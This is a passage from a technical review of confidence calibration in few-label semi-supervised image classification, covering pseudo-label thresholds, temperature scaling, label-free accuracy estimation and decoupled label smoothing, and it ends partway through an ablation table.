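Training on pseudo-labels can widen a small difference in confidence between label budgets. If 60% of images pass the threshold at one budget and 80% at another, the unlabelled loss includes a third more images at the second budget. The budget with higher confidence early in training can therefore end with a much larger gap, whether or not it has more labels.

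Gan and Wei's Wide ResNet also trained on pseudo-labels, and its mean confidence ranked the budgets correctly. The gap condition may explain why. A network that starts from random weights usually gains more accuracy from extra labels than a pretrained one, so its gap would have to change more to reverse the order.

### Ranking classes

The same condition applies to any two groups of images, including two classes. Pseudo-labelling methods often rank classes by difficulty, but usually by counting confident predictions. FlexMatch, a successor to FixMatch, lowers the confidence threshold for classes with few confident pseudo-labels. Gan and Wei use a similar count, the learning pace, to change the loss instead.

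They divide each class's count by the largest class count to get $\beta_k$, and set the class's margin to $\Delta_k = 1 - \beta_k$. When the model trains on an image of class $y$, the loss adds $\alpha_t \Delta_y$ to the logit of every other class, so the true class needs a higher logit to reach the same loss. The multiplier $\alpha_t$ is 8 times the difference between the largest and smallest $\beta$, so the correction disappears when all classes have the same count.

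The count of confident labels for each class includes mistakes. At N4, CIFAR-100 has 496 unlabelled images per class. Suppose a model confidently labels 450 seals and 350 otters as seals, 100 otters as otters, and all 496 sunflowers as sunflowers. The counts are 800 for seals, 496 for sunflowers and 100 for otters, so the margins are 0, 0.38 and 0.875. Sunflowers therefore look harder than seals, although the model labels every sunflower correctly and 44% of its seal labels are wrong.

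The correction still helps in this example, because it pushes the model to score otters well above the seal class in training. With $\alpha_t = 7$, it adds 6.1 to every rival's logit when the model trains on an otter. When Gan and Wei removed the margins, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 3.74 points at N4, 0.80 at N25 and 0.45 at N100. The count seems to be a good guide to which classes the model favours, but a weaker one to which classes are hard.

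FlexMatch's results show how this can go wrong. On CIFAR-100, it beat FixMatch by about two points at N4 but was slightly worse at N25. On Semi-Aves, a collection of bird photographs, Gan and Wei added images of species that had no labelled examples to the unlabelled data. Accuracy fell from 65.52% to 60.15% for FixMatch and from 64.60% to 57.96% for FlexMatch. Gan and Wei attributed FlexMatch's larger drop to its lower thresholds, which let in more images of these species.

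Unequal class sizes make the count less reliable. *ULFine* (2025) compared a linear probe with lightweight fine-tuning (PEFT) on a version of CIFAR-100 where some classes have many more images than others. Fine-tuning produced far fewer wrong pseudo-labels, but the fine-tuned model was more confident in its wrong ones. A confidence threshold therefore removes a smaller share of these errors, and each one that passes adds to the wrong class's count.

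A single correction for the whole model can't fix differences between classes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained on unequal class sizes that are overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones. A uniform adjustment can make average confidence match overall accuracy while worsening the mismatch between classes. The paper's tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class on labelled validation images, which is difficult when labels are scarce. Pandey and colleagues held out two images per class, so the measured accuracy of a class could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

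### Ranking single images

Gan and Wei tried to correct the confidences by multiplying each one by the ratio of pseudo-label accuracy to mean confidence. This makes mean confidence equal accuracy, which automatically puts the budgets in the right order. But every image gets the same multiplier, so the order of the images doesn't change. After the correction, FixMatch was still very confident in many wrong predictions.

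Images from unfamiliar classes cause another problem, because the model's accuracy on them is zero and all of its confidence in them is overconfidence. Suppose half of an unlabelled pool comes from such classes. If the model's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.84 on the familiar half, and its mean confidence is 0.60 on the other half, its mean confidence over the pool is 0.72 but its accuracy is only 0.42. The same model can therefore have very different mean confidences on two pools with different shares of unfamiliar images.

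### Estimating accuracy without labels

Gan and Wei's correction needs the model's accuracy, which is unknown when the images have no labels. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate it from the model's outputs. The simplest is to use mean confidence, and the error of that estimate is exactly the confidence gap.

Difference of confidences measures the gap between mean confidence and accuracy on labelled validation images, then subtracts it from mean confidence on the unlabelled images to estimate their accuracy. The error in this estimate is the change in the gap between the two sets. Average thresholded confidence chooses a cut-off so that the share of validation images with confidence above it equals validation accuracy. Its estimate is the share of unlabelled images above the same cut-off.

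Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested these and other measures on two tasks in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*. In the first, one model classifies many test sets, and the measure should track its accuracy across them. Mean confidence did this fairly well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.863, where 1 means a straight line predicts accuracy perfectly. In the second, many models classify the same test set, and the measure should rank them by accuracy. Mean confidence did worse here, with an average rank correlation of 0.656, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation.

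Comparing label budgets means comparing models, because each budget produces a different one. On ImageNetV2, Deng and colleagues found that mean confidence had a rank correlation of 0.709 with accuracy. Subtracting each model's gap between confidence and accuracy on validation data raised the correlation to 0.988, which also suggests that mean confidence ranked the models poorly largely because their gaps differed.

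Subtracting the gap only works if the gap stays the same on new data. On a group of datasets with larger shifts, including tumour slides and wildlife photographs, the correlation was 0.547 with the subtraction and 0.567 without it.

Deng and colleagues got the best overall results with the nuclear norm, which needs no labels. It is the sum of the singular values of a matrix of predicted probabilities, with a row for each image and a column for each class. The singular values measure how much the rows vary in different directions. After scaling, the nuclear norm is 1 if the model predicts every image's class with full confidence and spreads its predictions evenly over the classes. If it assigns every image to the same class with full confidence, the nuclear norm is only 0.1 with 100 classes, although mean confidence is 1 in both cases. The nuclear norm averaged an $R^2$ of 0.984 on the first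 task and a rank correlation of 0.883 on the second.

That makes the nuclear norm useful for models that favour some classes, as Gan and Wei's did, but it doesn't correct confidence that is too high or too low. Suppose a model spreads its predictions evenly over $K$ classes, gives each prediction a confidence of $c$, and splits the remaining probability equally among the other classes. The singular values are then proportional to 1, once, and to $(Kc - 1)/(K - 1)$, repeated $K - 1$ times. These add up to $Kc$, which scaling turns into exactly $c$, the mean confidence. For such models, the nuclear norm would put label budgets in the same wrong order as mean confidence. Deng and colleagues ranked 90 vision-language models along with ordinary classifiers, but they used the vision-language models zero-shot, so their results don't show how well the nuclear norm ranks models tuned on few labels.

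*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a pretrained model, to help estimate another model's error rate on unlabelled images. The method, FRAP, runs both models on the same images. CLIP's raw similarity scores are severely underconfident when used as logits, so FRAP rescales them until CLIP's probabilities are as close as possible to the evaluated model's. It then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model on each image, and scores each image by how well the evaluated model's output agrees with the average. The estimated error rate is the share of images that score below a threshold fitted on labelled validation images.

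Across 18 test settings, mean confidence differed from true accuracy by 12.30 points on average, and FRAP's estimate differed by 6.53. Subtracting the validation gap didn't help; the average error was 12.70 points. Much of FRAP's improvement may come from its threshold rather than from CLIP, because the average error was 8.10 points when random probabilities replaced CLIP's, and 8.45 for average thresholded confidence, which uses no second model.

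FRAP handles a miscalibrated CLIP only when CLIP is the reference. It evaluated ordinary networks such as ResNets, whose confidence scale is usually more informative than CLIP's raw similarities. If the evaluated model were as underconfident as Pandey and colleagues' transformer, the rescaling would make CLIP underconfident to match. If it were a tuned copy of CLIP, the two models would probably share many mistakes, and their agreement would be weaker evidence of accuracy. The labelled threshold could correct some of this, but only if the validation images resemble the test images.

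Small differences in accuracy are hard to detect with any of these methods. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) reports that rankings were reliable only when true accuracies varied enough. That study used text classifiers, but there is reason to expect the same for images. An estimator that is off by six points on average can usually rank models with 60% and 85% accuracy correctly, but not models with 84% and 86%, unless its errors are nearly the same for both.

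Measuring accuracy directly also takes many labels at this scale. With separate test sets, each model would need about 2,250 labelled test images for the 2.12-point difference between N25 and N100 to be twice its standard error. That is nearly as many as the 2,500 labels in the whole N25 training set, though testing both models on the same images would reduce the number.

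## Temperature scaling and other corrections after training

Temperature scaling, the standard way to correct a model's confidence, fits one number on labelled images that the model didn't train on and leaves its weights unchanged. The same images can also be used to measure accuracy. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error from Pandey and colleagues' underconfident transformers. But it is hard to hold out labelled images when there are only four per class, and the correction can make confidence worse on images that differ from the held-out ones.

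### How temperature scaling works

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues proposed the method in their 2017 paper on calibration. It is a one-parameter version of Platt scaling, an older technique that fits a curve to a classifier's raw scores. It divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature $T$, before softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the predicted class never changes.

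The usual way to choose $T$ is to run the finished model on $n$ held-out labelled images and take the value with the lowest cross-entropy:

$$T^{*} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(T)$$

The images used for fitting have to be new to the model, because fitting on training images that it already classifies correctly would push every confidence to 1.

With two classes, it is easy to see what the fit does. Let $m_i$ be the predicted class's logit lead on image $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

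$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,\bigl(c_i - \sigma(m_i/T)\bigr) = 0,$$

where $\sigma(m_i/T)$ is the confidence after scaling. The expression in brackets is the outcome minus the confidence. The fitted temperature makes these differences cancel out, with each image counting in proportion to its lead. If every image has the same lead, confidence ends up equal to accuracy. With five images per class on CIFAR-100, Pandey and colleagues' transformer needed logits about 1.7 times as large, which corresponds to a temperature of about 0.6.

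### Temperature can change the order of images

Dividing the logits by $T$ can change which of two images has the higher confidence, but only when there are three or more classes. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, and dividing by $T$ keeps the gaps in the same order. With three classes, suppose one image has logits of 3, 2.5 and −10, and another has logits of 3, 1.7 and 1.7. At $T = 1$ the second image has the higher confidence (0.65 against 0.62), but at $T = 2$ the first does (0.56 against 0.49).

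| Temperature | Confidence on (3, 2.5, −10) | Confidence on (3, 1.7, 1.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The second image has the higher confidence at a temperature of 1, but the first does at 4, and the order changes at about 1.15. At low temperatures, confidence depends almost entirely on the top logit's lead over the runner-up, which is 0.5 for the first image and 1.3 for the second. At high temperatures, it depends on how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits, and that distance is much larger for the first image because one of its logits is −10.

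Temperature scaling can therefore raise or lower the AUROC. But the temperature isn't chosen to separate right predictions from wrong ones, and adjusting this one number can do little to improve the separation. If the confidences of right and wrong predictions overlap heavily, as Gan and Wei found, they will probably still overlap after scaling.

The same limit applies when confidence is used to filter pseudo-labels. With two classes, an image passes a threshold of 0.7 after scaling if its lead is at least $0.85\,T$. A temperature of 2 therefore has the same effect as raising the threshold on the original confidences to 0.84. Scaling gives the threshold a more consistent meaning across models, but moving the threshold without scaling could select the same images.

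### One temperature for each label budget

Average confidence can rank label budgets in the wrong order only if the gap between confidence and accuracy differs across budgets, and a separate temperature for each budget can remove that gap. In 2023, Clarté and colleagues proposed choosing the temperature at which mean confidence on held-out images equals accuracy on the same images. Mean confidence then ranks the budgets exactly as held-out accuracy does.

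Fitting the temperature by cross-entropy, as is usual, doesn't guarantee that mean confidence matches accuracy, because it gives more weight to images with larger leads. Suppose a two-class model has a lead of 1 on half of its images and gets 70% of them right, and has a lead of 4 on the other half and gets 90% right. Its accuracy is 80%, and a temperature of 1.48 makes its mean confidence match. Minimising cross-entropy instead gives a temperature of 1.69, which leaves mean confidence at 0.78. That two-point error is small, but it is about as large as the difference in accuracy between Gan and Wei's models at N25 and N100. If only one of the two models had such an error, the two budgets could end up tied in mean confidence.

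Restoring the order this way isn't needed to rank the budgets, because the labels used to fit the temperatures also give each model's accuracy, which can rank them directly. The same is true in active learning, where the budget grows in rounds and each round needs its own temperature. Calibration does give usable probabilities for single images. A user can accept predictions at 0.95 and send those at 0.5 to a person, knowing roughly how many mistakes each group contains.

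### What held-out labels cost

A temperature is less reliable when it is fitted on fewer images. If the true accuracy is $a$, the accuracy measured on $n$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. At 70% accuracy, that is about 10 points with 20 images and 3 points with 200. When confidence barely separates right predictions from wrong ones, the corrected confidence has an error of about this size. The error is somewhat smaller when confidence separates them well, because confidence then accounts for part of the variation in which predictions are right.

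Errors of this size matter most when comparing budgets. If Gan and Wei's N25 and N100 models were each tested on a separate set of 200 images, their measured accuracies would be in the right order only about seven times in ten. Temperatures that match confidence to those accuracies would put the models' average confidence in the same order, even when it is wrong.

Pandey and colleagues held out two validation images per class at every label budget, or 20 images for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. With one training image per class, the validation set is twice the size of the training set. Adding a second training image per class raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by about 16 points, so training on the two held-out images as well would probably raise it by at least that much. With ten training images per class, holding out two sacrifices much less accuracy, since doubling the budget to twenty added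 less than two points.

Cross-validation can fit the temperature without permanently holding out any labeled images. With five images per class, one can train five models, each with a different image per class held out, and collect each model's logits for its held-out images. All 500 images then help to fit the temperature, and the final model trains on all of them. This requires five extra training runs. The temperature is also fitted to models trained on slightly fewer labels than the final one, so it may not suit the final model if confidence changes quickly with the number of labels.

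### How the corrections compare with few labels

Pandey and colleagues compared several corrections for VPT on CIFAR-100, all fitted on the same 200 validation images. The table gives the ECE.

| Correction | 1 image per class | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | 0.494 | 0.517 | 0.501 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.092 | 0.074 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Parameterised temperature scaling | 0.145 | 0.129 | 0.096 | 0.083 |
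| Isotonic regression | 0.091 | 0.104 | 0.103 | 0.085 |
| Base-rate adjustment, one model | 0.077 | 0.080 | 0.044 | 0.034 |
| Base-rate adjustment, three-model ensemble | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.036 | 0.031 |

Temperature scaling removed about three quarters of the error with one image per class and more than nine tenths with ten. The two more flexible standard methods mostly did worse. Parameterised temperature scaling trains a small neural network to pick a temperature for each image, and isotonic regression fits a rising step curve from confidence to accuracy. Both seem too flexible to fit well with 200 images.

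Sampling error probably accounts for much of the calibration error that remained after temperature scaling at ten images per class. At that accuracy, a sample of 200 images would put the corrected confidence off by about two percentage points on average, and the ECE was 0.036. With one image per class, the same sample size would put it off by about three points, but the ECE was 0.092. The remaining error suggests that a single temperature couldn't fit the whole range of confidences with one image per class.

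The base-rate adjustment is Pandey and colleagues' own correction. It replaces the single starting unit that their evidential model adds to each class's evidence $e_k$ with an amount that depends on the evidence:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + K\left(\frac{e_k - e_{\min}}{e_{\min}}\right)^{m}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $e_{\min}$ is the evidence for the weakest class, and $m$ is chosen on the validation images. Suppose three classes have evidence of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With one starting unit added to each, the first class has a confidence of 0.38. The adjustment raises it to 0.74 at $m = 1$ and 0.89 at $m = 2$. A class with more evidence always gets a larger $\alpha_k$, so the predicted class stays the same.

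Pandey and colleagues describe this as strengthening the model's belief in its pretrained knowledge. Arithmetically, it is close to temperature scaling. The evidence $e_k$ is the exponential of the logit $z_k$, so for a class well above the weakest one, the added term is approximately $K e^{m(z_k - z_{\min})}$, which is much larger than $e_k$. Turning these terms into probabilities gives nearly the same result as applying softmax to the logits multiplied by $m$, which is a temperature of $1/m$. With five images per class and no penalty on wrong evidence, the best value they tried was $m = 2$. This corresponds to a temperature of 0.5, not far from the rough estimate of 0.6 for the softmax model. The similarity would also explain why the single adjusted model and temperature scaling have almost the same ECE from two images per class upwards.

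The right amount of correction also depends on the number of labeled images per class. Without the penalty, $m = 2$ gave an ECE of 0.031 at five images per class but 0.162 at twenty, where $m = 1.5$ gave 0.060. A correction chosen with fewer labels can therefore turn an underconfident model into an overconfident one. The adjustment can also help a model that starts out overconfident. It reduced the ECE of the fully fine-tuned transformer from 0.118 to 0.037.

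The ensemble averages three evidential models, each trained with a different random start and a different penalty on wrong evidence. It had the lowest ECE at every budget and raised accuracy from 77.6% to 80.1% with five images per class. But it takes three training runs, and the comparison doesn't include an ensemble of three ordinary softmax models with temperature scaling. Its ECE was 0.005 to 0.025 lower than that of a single temperature, and this difference may come mostly from averaging.

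The results on CIFAR-10 are better than expected from only 20 validation images. With one training image per class, accuracy was 70% and the adjusted model had an ECE of 0.027, even though sampling error could shift the corrected confidence by several percentage points. One possible reason is that Pandey and colleagues searched only six values of $m$, from 0.5 to 3. A coarse search is less sensitive to small fluctuations in the sample, and the ECE varied so little across five runs that the search may have selected the same value each time. This works if one of the six values happens to suit the model.

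### Corrections that need fewer labels or none

CLIP's own zero-shot predictions can replace the held-out labels. Murugesan and colleagues rescale each image's logits after tuning so that their range equals the range that untuned CLIP gives for the same image. This is the same as giving each image its own temperature:

$$T_i = \frac{\max_k z_{ik} - \min_k z_{ik}}{\max_k z^{0}_{ik} - \min_k z^{0}_{ik}},$$

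where $z^0_{ik}$ are the zero-shot logits. If tuning has stretched an image's logits from a range of 10 to a range of 15, the temperature is 1.5. The method needs no labels, only a second set of predictions from the original CLIP.

On the four shifted versions of ImageNet, with a vision transformer, this correction lowered the average ECE of CoOp from 6.61% to 4.90% and of CLIP-Adapter from 7.82% to 4.38%, compared with 4.78% for zero-shot CLIP. Matching the zero-shot range matters, because halving that range raised CoOp's ECE on the ResNet version from 7.82% to 24.44%.

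Test-time prompt tuning improved less. Across eleven datasets, its average ECE fell from 11.27% to 9.26%, still well above zero-shot CLIP's 5.04%. On textures, it fell from 25.29% to 21.09%. Murugesan and colleagues also tried C-TPT, a version of test-time tuning designed for better calibration. Its average ECE fell from 6.33% to 5.22%, but on photographs of cars it rose from 0.87% to 2.55%.

The method assumes that the zero-shot scale suits the tuned model. If tuning makes CLIP much more accurate on the classes it was tuned on, the zero-shot scale may make its confidence on them too low. Sharifdeen and colleagues found underconfidence on those classes. Untuned CLIP is also badly calibrated on some images. A transformer pretrained on class labels, like the one Pandey and colleagues used, has no zero-shot classifier to supply a scale.

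For such a model, one could choose the temperature so that mean confidence matches an accuracy estimated without labels on the new images, rather than a measured one. But at 70% accuracy, measuring accuracy on about 30 labelled images would give an average error as small as FRAP's 6.53 points, and FRAP needs some labelled images for its threshold anyway.

### Temperatures that vary from image to image

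Two methods from 2026 still divide the logits by a temperature but let the temperature depend on the image. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SMART, which trains a 49-parameter network to compute the temperature from the logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits.

They justify the margin by showing that it limits which temperatures can produce a given confidence. If the margin is $m$ and the target confidence $\hat p$ is above one half, then

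$$\frac{m}{\log\bigl((K-1)/S\bigr)} \;\le\; T \;\le\; \frac{m}{\log(1/S)}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{\hat p} - 1.$$

With ten classes and a margin of 2 between the two largest logits, the temperature that gives a target confidence of 0.8 must lie between 0.56 and 1.44. With 100 classes, the lower limit drops to 0.33. The margin is more informative than the top logit, which gives no limits on its own. Both limits are proportional to the margin, so the range widens as the margin grows, whereas the paper states that it narrows.

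SMART also replaces the usual fitting objective, cross-entropy, with a smoothed version of the ECE. Guo, Tao and colleagues made this change because, when they trained SMART's network with cross-entropy on ImageNet, the loss fell for all 80 epochs but the ECE began to rise after epoch 30. The change matters much less for ordinary temperature scaling, which fits a single temperature. On an ImageNet transformer, it lowered the ECE from 3.73% to 3.08% for temperature scaling and from 3.62% to 0.48% for SMART.

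Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, use only two fitted numbers. Their method, QaTS, looks up where an image's confidence ranks among the calibration images. If $q(x)$ is the share of calibration images with confidence no higher than that of image $x$, its temperature is

$$T(x) = a\,\bigl(1 - q(x)\bigr) + b, \qquad a, b > 0.$$

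The most confident images get a temperature near $b$ and the least confident get one near $a + b$. On CIFAR-100 with a base-size vision transformer, the ECE was 10.79% without correction, 9.43% with a single temperature and 2.26% with QaTS. Adding parameters to the temperature function hardly improved this result and raised the ECE on corrupted images and on data with unequal class sizes.

Neither method changes the predicted class, but both can reorder images by confidence much more than a single temperature can. Their value with very few labels is less certain. The SMART paper recommends its method for as few as 50 validation images, but it also reports that every method it compared struggled when validation data were minimal, and 49 parameters is a lot to fit on 50 images. In Pandey and colleagues' comparison, a single temperature beat a network that chose one for each image at every budget.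 QaTS seems the better candidate because it has only two parameters. But because $a$ can't be negative, it suits models that are most overconfident on their least confident predictions. A model with the opposite pattern would gain little from it over an ordinary temperature.

### When the images change

A temperature fitted on one kind of image can fail on another. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperatures on a tenth of the ordinary ImageNet validation photographs. On the rest, temperature scaling cut the ECE of ConvNeXt from 0.094 to 0.016. They then applied the same temperatures to corrupted photographs. For EVA, one of the recent models that start out underconfident, the ECE was 0.018 higher with temperature scaling than without it at the second-highest level of corruption, and 0.034 higher at the highest. The three more elaborate methods they tried also made EVA's calibration worse at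 both levels.

This happens because the correction and the shift both raise confidence relative to accuracy. An underconfident model needs a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence, and corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence. Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.77 and an accuracy of 0.86 on clean images, which calls for a temperature of about 0.67. If its uncorrected confidence on badly corrupted images is 0.58 and its accuracy is 0.55, the same temperature raises confidence to 0.62, and overconfidence grows from three points to seven.

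For an overconfident model, the fitted temperature is above 1, so it still lowers confidence after a distribution shift, but not enough. Chakraborty and colleagues fitted their corrections on clean CIFAR-100 images and tested them on corrupted ones. At the highest severity, the uncorrected transformer had an ECE of 32.96%, which a single temperature reduced to 29.27% and QaTS to 9.89%. They argue that corruption changes the size of confidences more than their order, and that QaTS starts from the order. That is plausible, but QaTS still applies the resulting temperature to the raw logits, so a change in their scale does affect the outcome.

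When tuning on few labels, it therefore matters whether the model was overconfident or underconfident before correction. Lowering the confidence of a model like Gan and Wei's would probably do no harm on unfamiliar images, but raising the confidence of one like Pandey and colleagues' could make it confidently wrong on images unlike the validation set.

Some published gains under shift are much larger, perhaps because of the images available for fitting the correction. Guo, Tao and colleagues report that a single temperature reduced a ResNet-50's ECE on sketches of ImageNet classes from 22.32% to 2.06%. A temperature fitted on ordinary photographs would be unlikely to do so well, so they probably fitted theirs on labelled sketches. If so, the result shows how well recalibration can work with labels from the new source, but not how well it works when a model meets a new source without warning.

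Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of calibration under dataset shift in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, training 420 models on eight tasks. The shifts were real, such as a different scanner for mammograms, a different staining protocol for tissue slides, or new locations for wildlife cameras. Some models started from random weights and others from pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv2. The pretrained models were better calibrated on shifted images whatever the correction, and a separate test suggested that this came from the pretraining rather than from their size.

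The most effective change for a single model was to add a few irrelevant images to the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, which belonged to none of the classes, and found that about one for every ten ordinary calibration images worked well. Temperature scaling with these extra images did at least as well under shift as a more complex method designed to handle shift. This is probably because no prediction on a texture can be right, so including textures favours a higher temperature, which lowers confidence on all images. Calibration on ordinary images often got worse, probably for the same reason, so the method could be a bad choice for a model that is already underconfident.

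The extra images need no labels, so the method is attractive when labels are scarce. But the study didn't restrict its models to a few images per class, so it can't show how well the method works with a calibration set of 20 or 200 images. The advantage also disappeared for ensembles of three models, which did best under shift when each model had its own temperature before averaging and the textures weren't used.

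Hekler and colleagues' biomedical results are consistent with Pandey and colleagues' comparison. Isotonic regression and a method based on smooth curves beat temperature scaling for every model on ImageNet, but temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable on the four medical datasets. Corrections of any kind helped less on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and retinal scans than on photographs of skin lesions.

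### Images with more than one reasonable label

Every method above treats the stored label as the truth, but people disagree about some images, and for those the stored label is only the majority's answer. For example, a held-out set might contain 80 clear images and 20 images of blurred animals that 60% of people call an otter and 40% call a seal. If the model always gives the majority answer, its accuracy on the stored labels is 100%, and fitting a temperature would drive every confidence to 1. Yet on the blurred images, a randomly chosen person would agree with the model only 60% of the time.

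Storing one random person's answer for each image removes that bias, but confidence can still be wrong on individual images. The model would agree with the stored labels on about 92 of the 100 images. If its logit lead is the same on all of them, the fitted temperature gives every image a confidence of 0.92. The ECE is then zero, although confidence is 8 points too low on the clear images and 32 points too high on the blurred ones.

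A better target is the full distribution of people's answers. The fit then minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h_{ik}\,\log p_{ik}(T),$$

where $h_{ik}$ is the share of people who gave image $i$ the label $k$. On average this has the same minimum as one random answer per image, but it is less noisy. It still yields a single temperature, which can give the blurred images lower confidence only if the model's logits already set them apart.

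Collecting five opinions on each of 200 validation images takes 1,000 judgements, ten times the number of labels in a training set with one image for each of 100 classes. Most projects with so few labels can collect only one answer per image, so their validation accuracy can't distinguish a hard image from an ambiguous one.

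## Label smoothing, and whether calibration is the right aim

Collecting labels from many people would give each image its own soft target, but few projects can afford it. Label smoothing is a substitute that needs no extra annotation. For every image, it takes the same fixed share of the target probability away from the label and divides it equally among all the classes. Because it acts during training, it can change a model's predictions as well as its confidence.

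Gan and Wei included a form of label smoothing in their remedy for cognitive deviation. At the strength they chose, it worsened calibration but seemed to make confidence reflect learning difficulty more closely, and they concluded that the two aims differ. Other researchers have found that label smoothing makes confidence worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones, which seems to contradict Gan and Wei's findings.

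### A finite target for the logits

With $K$ classes and a smoothing strength $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the target for class $k$ on an image with label $y$ is

$$t_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}(k = y) + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

With 100 classes and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the target is 0.505 for the label and 0.005 for each other class. The gradient on each logit is still the predicted probability minus the target, so it reaches zero when the label's probability is 0.505. That happens when the label's logit is ahead of every other logit by

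$$\log\frac{t_y}{t_k} = \log\Bigl(1 + \frac{K(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\Bigr) = \log 101 \approx 4.6.$$

Training on hard labels can widen this gap indefinitely, but training on smoothed labels narrows it once it exceeds its best value. At a confidence of 0.9, the gradient on the label's logit is +0.395, so the next step lowers the confidence. Weaker smoothing allows a larger gap. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the label's target is 0.9505 and the best gap is about 7.6.

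The cap also limits the feedback from pseudo-labels. A hard pseudo-label pushes the model's confidence in its own prediction towards 1, while one smoothed with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ pushes it only towards 0.505. But the cap is the same for right and wrong pseudo-labels, and it doesn't depend on how accurate the model is.

Label smoothing is therefore a poor remedy for underconfidence. Pandey and colleagues' transformer had a mean confidence of about 0.25 with five images per class on CIFAR-100. At that confidence, the gradient on the correct class's logit is −0.75 with hard labels but −0.255 with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so label smoothing would make the logits grow even more slowly.

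In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found that label smoothing, already a common way to raise accuracy in image classification, speech recognition and translation, also brought networks' confidence closer to their accuracy. But when they used distillation to train a smaller "student" model on a larger model's output probabilities, the student did worse if the larger model had been trained with label smoothing. This suggests that smoothing removes useful information from the probabilities.

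### Decoupled label smoothing

Gan and Wei's full method, FineSSL, puts two classifiers on top of the same prompt-tuned CLIP image encoder. The main classifier produces the predictions and the pseudo-labels, and it trains on hard labels with the class margins that counter its bias towards some classes. The auxiliary classifier, a single linear layer, trains on the true labels of the labelled images and on smoothed pseudo-labels ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) for the unlabelled ones.

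"Decoupled" means that training stops the auxiliary classifier's gradients before they reach the encoder, so smoothing cannot alter the features that both classifiers use. When Gan and Wei let these gradients through, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 0.59 points at N4 and 0.28 at N25, but rose by 0.12 at N100.

The auxiliary classifier's confidence is used only to set the weight of each unlabelled image $u$ in the main classifier's loss:

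$$\psi(u) = \gamma \max_k\, p^{\text{aux}}_k(u), \qquad \gamma = 3.$$

This weight replaces FixMatch's threshold, so every unlabelled image contributes. An image with an auxiliary confidence of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.5, and one with 0.1 gets 0.3. The weights need to be higher for correct pseudo-labels than for wrong ones, but they don't need to be calibrated, because $\gamma$ can rescale them.

### The calibration test

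To show that cognitive deviation differs from miscalibration, Gan and Wei compared FixMatch with FineSSL at two smoothing strengths on CIFAR-100. FineSSL had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than FixMatch with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ but a higher one with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Even so, the stronger smoothing separated the confidences of right and wrong pseudo-labels much more clearly. With the weaker smoothing, many wrong pseudo-labels still received high weights. The average confidence of models trained with decoupled label smoothing also followed the order of the label budgets, unlike that of FixMatch with VPT.

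The effect on calibration is what the targets imply. If a classifier learned the smoothed probabilities exactly, its mean confidence would be

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \frac{\varepsilon}{K},$$

where $a$ is its accuracy. The table applies this formula to FineSSL's accuracies on CIFAR-100.

| Label budget | Accuracy | Mean confidence at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | Mean confidence at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
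|---|---|---|---|
| N4 | 80.44% | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| N25 | 84.51% | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| N100 | 86.66% | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Such a classifier would be underconfident by about 4 points with weak smoothing and about 40 with strong smoothing, but it would still rank the budgets correctly at both strengths. The confidence gap is $-\varepsilon(a - 1/K)$, so it changes between two budgets by only $\varepsilon$ times the change in accuracy, which is never enough to reverse their order.

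This supports Gan and Wei's distinction, but it doesn't fully explain their result. The formula assumes that the labels are correct, while FineSSL learns mostly from its own pseudo-labels. With pseudo-labels, confidence depends on how consistent the model's answers are, which may not match how often they are right.

The evidence for clearer separation is also less direct than it looks. Gan and Wei compared histograms of confidences that they had rescaled to make each model's mean confidence equal its accuracy. For a model with a mean confidence of 0.41 and an accuracy of 0.80, this nearly doubles every confidence and every distance between two confidences. For an overconfident model, it shrinks them. The rescaling alone can therefore make the groups look further apart in one histogram and closer together in the other. It can't change AUROC, so AUROC would show whether strong smoothing improved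 the separation.

### How much the component adds

Gan and Wei conclude that reducing cognitive deviation improves performance more than better calibration does. Their ablation, which removes parts of the method one at a time, supports this only when the unlabelled images include unfamiliar classes.

| Version of FineSSL | CIFAR-100, N4 | CIFAR-100, N25 | CIFAR-100, N100 | Semi-Aves | Semi-Aves with unfamiliar species |
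|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.44% | 84.51% | 86.66% | 67.25% | 61.12% |
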